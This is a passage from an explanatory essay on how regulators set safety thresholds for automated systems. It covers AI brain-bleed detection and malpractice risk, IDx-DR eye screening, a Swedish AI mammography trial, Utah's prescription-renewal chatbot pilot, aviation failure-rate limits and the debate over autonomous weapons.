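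Few radiologists seem to work this way at present. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with the help of an AI that detects brain bleeds. Only two agreed that they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, and fewer than one in five thought its false alarms were acceptably rare. They may well be right to overrule it so often, but mock jurors judged doctors most harshly when they wrongly overruled an AI.

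She could also refuse to use the AI, so that no record exists of an alarm she dismissed. That would improve her chances in each case that reaches a jury, but a good AI should also reduce the number of bleeds she misses. If the AI flags every bleed she still overlooks, and each missed bleed is as likely as before to end in court, using it raises her chance of losing each case from 56.3% to 72.9%. It would then have to prevent about 23% of her misses to leave her legal risk unchanged. If it prevents more than that, avoiding it would increase her own legal risk as well as her patients' risk of harm. If most hospitals adopt such systems, jurors may also start to ask why she worked without one.

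Changing the order of work could reduce the pressure on radiologists to defer to the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. 75% sided with the patient when she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when she had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The miss and the harm were the same in both cases, but the earlier reading is some evidence that she had formed her own opinion and not just ignored the AI's warning. Reading the scan twice also takes more of her time, which is a problem if the hospital bought the AI because it had too few radiologists.

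These mock jurors all read a short summary and answered without hearing competing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. They could find fault only with the doctor. In the prostate survey, by contrast, 76% of the men said the hospital should be responsible for a misdiagnosis involving AI, 70% named the radiologist and 55% the developer. If courts also spread responsibility this widely, a radiologist would have less reason to defer to the AI against her own judgement, and developers would have more reason to reduce false alarms.

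## How regulators admit medical AI for eye screening, mammography and prescriptions

No common rule sets how good a medical AI must be before it is used on patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a system that screens for diabetic eye disease after it beat two fixed scores. Swedish researchers tested AI for breast screening against the radiologists whose work it would partly replace. Utah let a chatbot start renewing prescriptions while doctors checked its decisions, without setting a score it had to reach.

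### A fixed score for eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina, and this damage is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, lets family doctors' offices do the examination. A staff member photographs both eyes, and software analyses the pictures in seconds. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software tells the patient either to see an eye specialist or to come back for screening in 12 months. IDx-DR was the first AI the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image.

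*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the test the system had to pass. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the system after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote. These grades were the reference standard, the answers that counted as correct.

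The researchers had complete results for 819 people:

| IDx-DR's result | Disease, according to the readers | No disease, or only mild |
|---|---|---|
| See a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Come back in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, here 173 out of 198, or 87.4%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 556 out of 621, or 89.5%. The published headline figures are 87.2% and 90.7%. The published specificity is higher because the researchers corrected for having recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases.

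The targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the company had discussed them with the FDA beforehand. Abràmoff and his co-authors call them "superiority endpoints", but the system only had to exceed these fixed percentages, and no ophthalmologist examined the same patients for comparison.

The statistical test was also less strict than the targets. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. With 198 cases, detecting about 81% would have been enough to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial is good evidence that IDx-DR finds more than three-quarters of cases, but not that it finds more than 85%.

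The 75% floor, set for a system that nobody checks, was slightly above the best human result in earlier studies that used the same grading scale. In those studies, ophthalmologists who looked into patients' eyes found on average 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. The comparison is rough because the studies involved different patients, and testing a group of doctors in the trial would have made it fairer. The reference standard was a good choice, because if ordinary examinations had supplied the correct answers, every case that the software found and the doctor missed would have counted as the software's mistake.

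Most of the cases IDx-DR missed were less urgent. It detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. The researchers lacked a full set of expert grades for 40 people, so they recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, which was still high enough to rule out a true sensitivity of 75%.

Testing in real clinics showed that the software missed 13 in every 100 cases. A regulator who relied on laboratory testing would have expected only three, because an almost identical version had found 97% of cases in a laboratory set of images.

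The trial measured only diabetic eye disease, whereas a specialist who examines an eye may notice other diseases. IDx-DR did not flag six people with a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration. A good score for diabetic eye disease is therefore no reason to give up ordinary eye examinations.

Many patients, though, would otherwise not be examined at all. Suppose that 200 of a practice's 1,000 diabetic patients have the disease, and that only half of the 1,000 would ever visit a specialist. A specialist who detects 73% of cases would find 73, and even a perfect one would find only 100. IDx-DR, used on everyone at a routine appointment, would find about 174. But the software can't treat patients, so if only half of those it flags then see a specialist, 87 get help and most of the advantage is lost.

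The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract for the system's diagnoses, which is exceptional, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. This makes sense for IDx-DR because no doctor reads the image and could share the blame. Other companies have since used similar tests. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) compares a rival system with reading-centre experts in more than 1,200 patients.

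### Permission to be slightly worse

Sweden already had a good breast cancer screening service, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. An AI system could pass a fixed score and still do worse than those radiologists, so *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported screening directly with the usual double reading. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one or the other. In the AI group, the software decided whether one radiologist or two should read each mammogram, and helped them spot suspicious areas.

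The researchers' main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. They set a *non-inferiority margin* of 20%, meaning that they designed the trial to rule out a shortfall of more than 20% against current practice. This margin limits how much worse the machine may be, whereas the margins people want for driverless cars specify how much better it must be.

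HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women with double reading and 1.55 with AI. To pass, the researchers had to show that the rate with AI was very unlikely to be 20% or more above the rate with double reading. A 20% increase would bring the rate to about 2.11 per 1,000, or 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

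The observed rate was 12% lower, but it rests on only about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other. A standard approximation gives the range of ratios between the two rates that is compatible with these counts:

(1.55 / 1.76) × e^(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)) ≈ 0.65 to 1.18

The true rate with AI could plausibly be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The top of the range is just under 20% higher, so AI passed, though not by much. The range also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the 12% reduction is not statistically significant. With the same two rates, a smaller or larger trial would have led to a different conclusion:

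| Women in the trial | Plausible ratio of AI's rate to double reading's | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 53,000 | 0.58 to 1.34 | AI might be more than 20% worse |
| 106,000 (the actual trial) | 0.65 to 1.18 | AI is not more than 20% worse |
| 640,000 | 0.78 to 0.99 | AI is better |

Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that screening with AI detected significantly more cancers than double reading (80.5% compared with 73.8%). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so about 15 in every 1,000 healthy women had a false alarm.

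The rise in detection is less impressive than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, which implies that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have come to light within two years, the AI group should have had roughly 76 fewer interval cancers. It had 11 fewer, and chance is unlikely to account for so large a gap. Most of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later or not at all. Early detection may save lives when a cancer would have appeared later, but it leads to unnecessary treatment when the cancer would never have appeared. The interval cancer rate was therefore a better main measure than the number of cancers detected. Encouragingly, the AI group also had fewer large interval cancers and fewer invasive ones.

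In this trial, the reason to accept a system that might be up to 20% worse was that AI reduced radiologists' screen-reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The same radiologists could then read about 1.8 times as many mammograms. If AI caused 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, screening another 7,000 women would find as many cancers as AI had missed, because double reading finds about five cancers per 1,000 women. The time saved on the first 100,000 women would let radiologists read mammograms for nearly 80,000 more. Gommers told AJMC, a medical publisher, that radiologists could also turn to other clinical work, which might shorten waiting times.

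The argument depends on what hospitals do with the time saved. If they use it to employ fewer radiologists, the women screened bear the added risk and the hospitals keep the savings. The argument also works only once, because the permitted increases compound. If the first system may have 20% more interval cancers than double reading, and each later system 20% more than the one before, the third could have 73% more than double reading (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). Each new system should have to match the original double reading rather than the system it replaces.

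At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the result is about radiologists working with AI and doesn't support leaving radiologists out.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic has used a chatbot to renew prescriptions in Utah since January 2026, under a state law that lets an AI policy office waive particular rules for companies that want to try out AI. The chatbot is meant to eventually work without a doctor in most cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows it to renew drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The original list of drugs it may renew has 192 entries, from vitamin D and hay fever tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives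 and blood thinners.

A patient proves her identity and photographs the bottle, and the system looks up her latest prescription in a national database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and any change in her health. If her answers fit its guidelines, the renewal goes to a pharmacy. Otherwise a doctor takes over. Doctors check the chatbot's decisions in stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
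|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement lists several things to measure, including how often doctors agree with the chatbot, but sets no minimum for any of them, so officials have to judge when it is safe enough to move on.

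The stages also include too few patients to detect rare dangers. If doctors found no seriously harmful renewals among the first 250 patients, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than 1.2% of renewals are seriously harmful. If they still found none after all 1,250 patients, the limit would be about 0.24%, or 240 in every 100,000 renewals.

When the pilot began, a state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). The figure probably comes from Doctronic's proposal to the state. The company's own researchers had compared the AI with doctors in 500 online urgent-care consultations and found that the treatment plans agreed in 99.2% of them. The comparison did not test renewals, and choosing a treatment for a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether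 someone who has taken a blood thinner for a year should stay on it.

Results from actual renewals are weaker, though still fairly good. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. At these rates, the chatbot would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would disagree with about 65 of them, and neither doctor would approve about 22.

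The 97% agreement rate is biased upward. A second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. A second doctor might have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first approved. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's presentation *Healthcare AI* says that reviewers agree with the chatbot as often as they agree with one another, which would make it equal to doctors on this measure.

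But a doctor and the chatbot can agree and both be wrong. The American College of Physicians objected in June that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to use independently. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the chatbot had gathered, so if it failed to ask a patient on blood thinners about signs of bleeding, the reviewer wouldn't know about the bleeding either. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, gave much the same example to The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and said he often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months.

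Eleven of the board's 14 members asked the state in April to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it began. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a good answer for stage one, but the board was worried about later stages. The state has since set up a working group with the board and taken at least one drug, for irregular heartbeats, off the list.

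The dispute is partly about whom the chatbot should be compared with. Doctronic says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks every patient about side effects may be more careful than ordinary practice but less careful than Smith. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also considers whether to require access to a patient's records, and compares this with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. As with driverless cars, the average professional and the careful professional are different standards, and the state's agreement doesn't specify which applies.

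The agreement is clearer about liability. Utah promises not to enforce its licensing rules against Doctronic, or against doctors who are only named on the chatbot's renewals, as long as the company follows the agreement's terms. Patients can still sue the company, which must also cover any claims against the state's regulators. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, states that about three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, and disagreements between doctors and the chatbot carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. It also states that there is no robust evidence of benefits yet. The pilot was still in stage one in August, seven months after it started.

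### Missed disease, false alarms, drift and access

Each threshold is strong against some dangers and weak against others:

| Danger | IDx-DR | Swedish mammography | Utah's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed disease | Sensitivity target of 85%, floor of 75% | At most 20% more interval cancers | Doctors' agreement, with no minimum |
| False alarms | Specificity target of 82.5%, floor of 77.5% | Specificity compared with double reading | Doctors judge whether referrals were needed |
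| Drift after approval | Not covered by the trial | Not covered by the trial | Monthly review of 5–10% of renewals |
| No access to a doctor | Screening at the family doctor's | Less work for each radiologist | Renewals online at any hour |

IDx-DR needed targets for both sensitivity and specificity because software could reach 100% sensitivity by referring every patient to a specialist, or 100% specificity by referring nobody. Even at a fixed specificity, the number of unnecessary referrals depends on how common the disease is. Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 have the disease, IDx-DR would correctly refer about 174 and wrongly refer about 74. If only 50 had the disease, it would correctly refer 44 and wrongly refer 88, so two in three referrals would be unnecessary.

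In Utah, a false alarm is a needless referral to a doctor. Doctors thought the chatbot was overly cautious in 31% of the clinical referrals they reviewed. This is the safer way to err, but a patient could run out of blood pressure pills while she waits to see a doctor. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help patients whom the system refers needlessly, but the doctors would not have reviewed the changed system. Some of the extra approvals might be mistakes, and the agreement rate measured before the change would not reflect them. For IDx-DR, by contrast, an outside firm locked the software before the trial began, so the results apply to a single version.

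Utah's monthly review is the only one of these safeguards aimed at drift, but it is weak. If the chatbot handled 10,000 renewals a month and an update made one in 1,000 of them dangerous, doctors reviewing 5% would see 500 renewals, and there would be a 61% chance that their sample included none of the ten dangerous ones (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs, and fewer of the rest, would find more of the serious errors for the same effort.

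### The FDA's position on AI that acts alone

The FDA has no general rule about how a medical AI must compare with a doctor. Its requirements depend largely on whether a doctor can check the AI's result. Under guidance from January 2026, the agency will not enforce its device rules against software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, provided the clinician can review the reasoning and data behind it (summarised in KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight*, 2026). Software that acts alone can't use this exemption, because nobody reviews its reasoning before its decision takes effect. The exemption is safe only if clinicians actually do the review, which busy clinicians may skip.

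Doctronic's chatbot seems to fall on the regulated side of this line once doctors stop approving its renewals. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the chatbot meets the FDA's definition of a medical device. Doctronic and Utah regard it as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Public Citizen, a consumer group, cites an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* which also concludes that the chatbot is probably a device, but adds that nothing will happen unless the FDA acts. In July an FDA spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. A company can therefore reach patients through a state waiver without meeting any federal standard of accuracy.

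Generative AI, which composes its answers instead of choosing from a fixed set, is harder to test than IDx-DR. IDx-DR can return only two results, so researchers could count its mistakes in one table. A chatbot may word the same question differently for two patients and get different answers. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, asking how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, published its report *GenAI*. Some lawyers doubt that the agency has authority over devices that do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

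The FDA's paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the idea but asks for refinements. Sorting devices this way is a sensible basis for deciding how much evidence to demand, and Utah's agreement is weaker for not doing it. The agreement sets the same review schedule for hay fever tablets and blood thinners, even though a wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill and a wrongly renewed hay fever tablet will rarely hurt anyone. On the FDA's two scales, the chatbot might need little evidence to renew hay fever tablets on its own and a great deal to renew blood thinners.

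The federal government has moved closer to Utah's approach. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that a new FDA pilot lets some generative AI devices reach patients before the agency has authorised them, with proof of safety to follow. As with driverless cars, early use is easier to defend if the regulator can withdraw a bad system quickly, but the regulator must first state what level of harm would lead it to do so. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the chatbot was put into use. The 250 patients in stage one could have supplied some of that data at little risk if the state had decided beforehand what result would count as a failure.

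## Aircraft and weapons, where beating a person is not the test

Aviation regulators decided decades ago how many harmful failures would be too many, and aircraft systems must meet that limit regardless of how well human pilots perform. Utah set no such limit on harmful renewals when it let a chatbot renew prescriptions. Autonomous weapons raise a different problem, because many critics would object to them even if they killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

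### One failure in a billion flight hours

The limits for American airliners appear in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how manufacturers can show that an aircraft's systems are safe. The more harm a failure could do, the less often it may happen:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
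|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The strictest limit goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They reasoned that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible failure to check this total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of failure that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share:

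(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000

Regulators originally set the absolute limit relative to how often aircraft were crashing at the time, and asked that new systems do no worse. The number has not changed since, because the FAA considers the resulting safety record acceptable.

The FAA does not treat these numbers as targets for the accident rate, and a manufacturer can't get a design approved just by meeting them. With very few exceptions, the design must also ensure that no single failure can destroy the aircraft, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that failure to be.

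### Why a learned system is hard to certify

Nobody can test an aircraft to this limit. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours takes about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years to log that many.

Manufacturers instead combine the larger failure probabilities of individual parts. If each of two flight computers fails once in 100,000 hours, either can fly the aircraft alone, and their failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion. But if one failure in 100 stops both computers at once, for example because of a shared software error, the chance rises to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the limit.

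Software errors are hard to put into such a calculation, because software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate as a pump does. The FAA accepts that complex systems can have too many possible states to test, so it lets manufacturers use "development assurance", in which engineers write down everything the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. They have to be more rigorous when a malfunction would do more harm.

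This method fits a learned system badly. For example, engineers can't write complete requirements for what a runway looks like in every kind of light and weather, which is partly why they train a neural network to find it in camera images. They can inspect every number inside the network and still not know when it will mistake a wet road for a runway, and it can make such errors even when nothing has broken.

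The network's error rate would probably also be far above the limit. If the network picked the wrong strip of ground on one approach in 10,000, and flights lasted two hours, it would make one error per 20,000 flight hours. That is 50,000 times the limit if every error would destroy the aircraft. A second copy of the network would make the same mistakes, so an independent check, such as satellite positioning, would have to catch all but one in every 50,000 errors.

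Pilots don't have to meet any such number. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so a manufacturer may assume that pilots will handle a failure correctly if the warning is clear and the task is reasonable. A machine that took over the task would become part of the aircraft's systems, and its errors would count against the limit. The guidance, read literally, could bar a machine that lands more safely than pilots do. This is a double standard, though regulators do control pilots' errors through training, regular tests and a second pilot who may notice what the first missed.

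A strict standard also leads to few extra deaths, because airliners with human crews already crash rarely. Suppose 300 people a year die in airliner accidents worldwide and pilots' mistakes cause half of these deaths. A machine that made half as many fatal mistakes would save 75 lives a year. Cars half as dangerous as human drivers would save about 20,000 lives a year in the United States alone if they did all the driving. RAND's argument against delay is therefore much weaker for airliners than for cars. The Americans in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study also seemed content with how safe airliners already are.

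### Rules that keep the pilot

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025 and expects them to "maintain the current level of safety". The benchmark is therefore the current safety of aviation as a whole, crews and aircraft together, and AI does not have to improve on it.

EASA sorts AI into three levels by how much a person still does. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI decides or acts under human oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention. *EASA's first regulatory proposal*, as reposted by Avionics and Testing Innovations, covers only Levels 1 and 2. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments closed in March, and the agency had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

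In June 2026 EASA also released a concept paper covering Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Some companies do not have to wait for the final rules, because EASA already applies its earlier concept papers to individual projects through special conditions.

Keeping a pilot in charge makes certification easier, because a wrong suggestion that the pilot notices does less harm than a wrong action. But a pilot whose assistant is nearly always right may stop checking, as supervisors of self-driving cars do. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can follow. It argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that calling a system AI is no reason to accept less control over it or less understanding of it.

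The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* takes a similarly gradual approach. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, which are harder to approve because they may change after passing the tests. The FAA also wants to gain experience with lower-risk uses first. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that FAA and EASA leaders now plan regular reviews of certification and flight-deck automation.

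### The aviation limit applied to cars

At an average of 30 mph, a billion hours of driving is 30 billion miles. About 327 people would die over that distance at the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless car allowed one death in a billion hours would therefore have to be more than 300 times as safe as the average driver. Its maker would need 90 billion miles without a death to prove it, which is over 300 times the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. The rule would also keep out a car that was 75% safer and could save 30,000 lives a year.

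But aviation regulators apply the number less strictly, to each kind of failure separately. If a car also had 100 kinds of failure that could kill someone, its total allowance would be one death in 10 million hours, about 69% fewer than human drivers cause. That is close to the middle of RAND's three thresholds.

The FAA's severity classes don't fit cars well either. Most fatal car crashes kill one person, which its table would class as hazardous, not catastrophic. If each of the 100 failures could happen once in 10 million hours, the cars could kill about 30 times as many people as human drivers do. The same table can set a standard far stricter or far more lenient than human driving, depending on how officials classify and count failures.

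When something fails, a car can usually slow down and stop, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Cars also share the road with careless drivers and pedestrians, so a car whose parts never failed could still be in fatal crashes.

### Arkin's case for lawful machines

In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, the Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that armies should be able to use lethal robots if the robots would obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do.

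Arkin's evidence about soldiers includes a US Army survey from Iraq in 2006. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth reported mistreating them. A robot would not feel fear or anger, or want to avenge dead friends. It wouldn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it could wait until it was more certain of its target. Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", software meant to block any strike that the laws of war or the army's rules forbid. He doesn't expect perfection, and he has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they can meet his standard.

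Arkin's argument is strong if soldiers often break the law and a machine would do so less, because most of the lives at stake are those of civilians who have no say in who is shooting. To check this, a regulator would need to know how often soldiers and machines attack unlawfully in similar conditions, counting the occasions when they rightly held fire, and there is no reliable record of this. A weapon's good record against warships on the open sea would be little evidence of how it would behave in a town, much as Waymo's record in cities is little evidence about freeways.

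The enemy will also try to make the machine fail. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, warns of hacking and deception and concludes that these weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

Fewer civilian deaths per attack might not mean fewer civilian deaths overall, either. If a machine killed half as many civilians per attack, but commanders ordered three times as many attacks because they no longer risked their own soldiers, total civilian deaths would rise by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

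### Sparrow's objection about responsibility

In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made an objection that doesn't depend on error rates. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. A human pilot who did this could stand trial for a war crime, but Sparrow thinks nobody could fairly be blamed for what the machine did.

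Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical, because he believes that fighting a just war requires someone who can justly answer for each death. When such a weapon chooses the wrong target, its programmers may have warned that this would sometimes happen, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less they control what it does. The commander sent it into battle but didn't choose the target and may have had no way to predict the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense, since it cannot suffer.

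One reply is that the commander should answer for what the machine does, because she knew it might choose wrongly and used it anyway. Sparrow considers this unfair to her. But an officer who orders artillery fire near a village also can't control where every shell lands, and people still hold her responsible for taking the risk. Sparrow's objection is more convincing against a machine that chooses its own targets across a whole country than against a missile that attacks any warship in a small area of sea. For driverless cars, a law that makes the manufacturer liable largely addresses the same worry, but for weapons, compensation would be a poor substitute for a war crimes trial.

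Even where the objection succeeds, it has to be weighed against the lives a better machine would save. Suppose soldiers unlawfully kill 100 civilians and courts convict someone for five of those deaths. If machines in their place would kill ten, and nobody could be convicted, ten deaths would go unpunished instead of 95. Sparrow could answer that somebody at least deserved punishment for each of the 100. That difference matters, but a civilian who might be among the 90 saved would have good reason to choose the machine.

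### The Red Cross on human judgement

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The definition doesn't require AI, so it includes landmines. Armed forces already use more advanced autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often with a person supervising.

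Under the laws of war, as the ICRC interprets them, people must judge whether each attack is lawful and can't delegate that judgement to a machine. Since the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike or when, she has to judge every possible strike before switching it on. She can do this for a ship's defences, because an incoming missile will still be a military target when the gun fires. Soldiers and buildings are harder to judge in advance, because a soldier may be wounded or surrender before the strike, and a civilian building may stop being a lawful target once the enemy stops using it.

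The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would limit the targets, area and duration of use of other autonomous weapons, and allow them to operate only where there were no civilians. People would have to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene.

This rules out the kind of evidence that regulators accept for driverless cars. A regulator can approve a car that makes few enough mistakes, even if nobody can predict the next one. The ICRC doubts that a commander can meet her legal duties if she knows only the probabilities of what a swarm of learning machines will do. Soldiers are unpredictable too, but each can judge the situation just before firing and be tried for judging it wrongly.

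More capable machines could answer some of these concerns. Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, asked how injured soldiers would be spared if nobody was there to recognise that they were out of the fight. If a machine could recognise them more reliably than a frightened soldier can, that would be a reason to use it. But Maurer also objected to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* asks whether humanity and the public conscience allow people to cede such decisions to machines. Anyone who believes the answer is no will object even if the machine never strikes the wrong person.

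A critic can reply that the victim dies whether a person or a machine chose her, and that more people would die if countries refused a more accurate weapon on principle. This reply is strong if the machine's advantage is large and well proven. But the laws of war have never been only about reducing deaths. In 1995 countries agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, even though a blinded soldier survives and one who is shot may not. The ban shows that governments sometimes reject a weapon for what it does to people rather than for how many it kills, though it doesn't prove that autonomous weapons are wrong.

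### American policy and the UN talks

The US Defense Department doesn't require autonomous weapons to outperform soldiers. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike.

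Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the department can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks don't need the reviews.

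The directive sets no maximum error rate, so a weapon that is worse than soldiers at recognising civilians could in principle pass. That is a good reason to add Arkin's comparison as a minimum where the data exist. The comparison shouldn't replace the directive's other requirements, though. A weapon that is better than soldiers could fail them because its operators can't stop it, and even a usually accurate weapon can do enormous harm if nobody can switch it off when it goes wrong.

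Countries have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade, in a forum that decides by consensus. The latest talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, also weakened the agreement to keep talking, which leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

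On 24 November the ICRC's president raised the issue at the UN Security Council. Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, argues that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. The treaty the ICRC wants sets no permitted rate of mistaken strikes, so an autonomous weapon that targets people could not be approved, however accurate it was.
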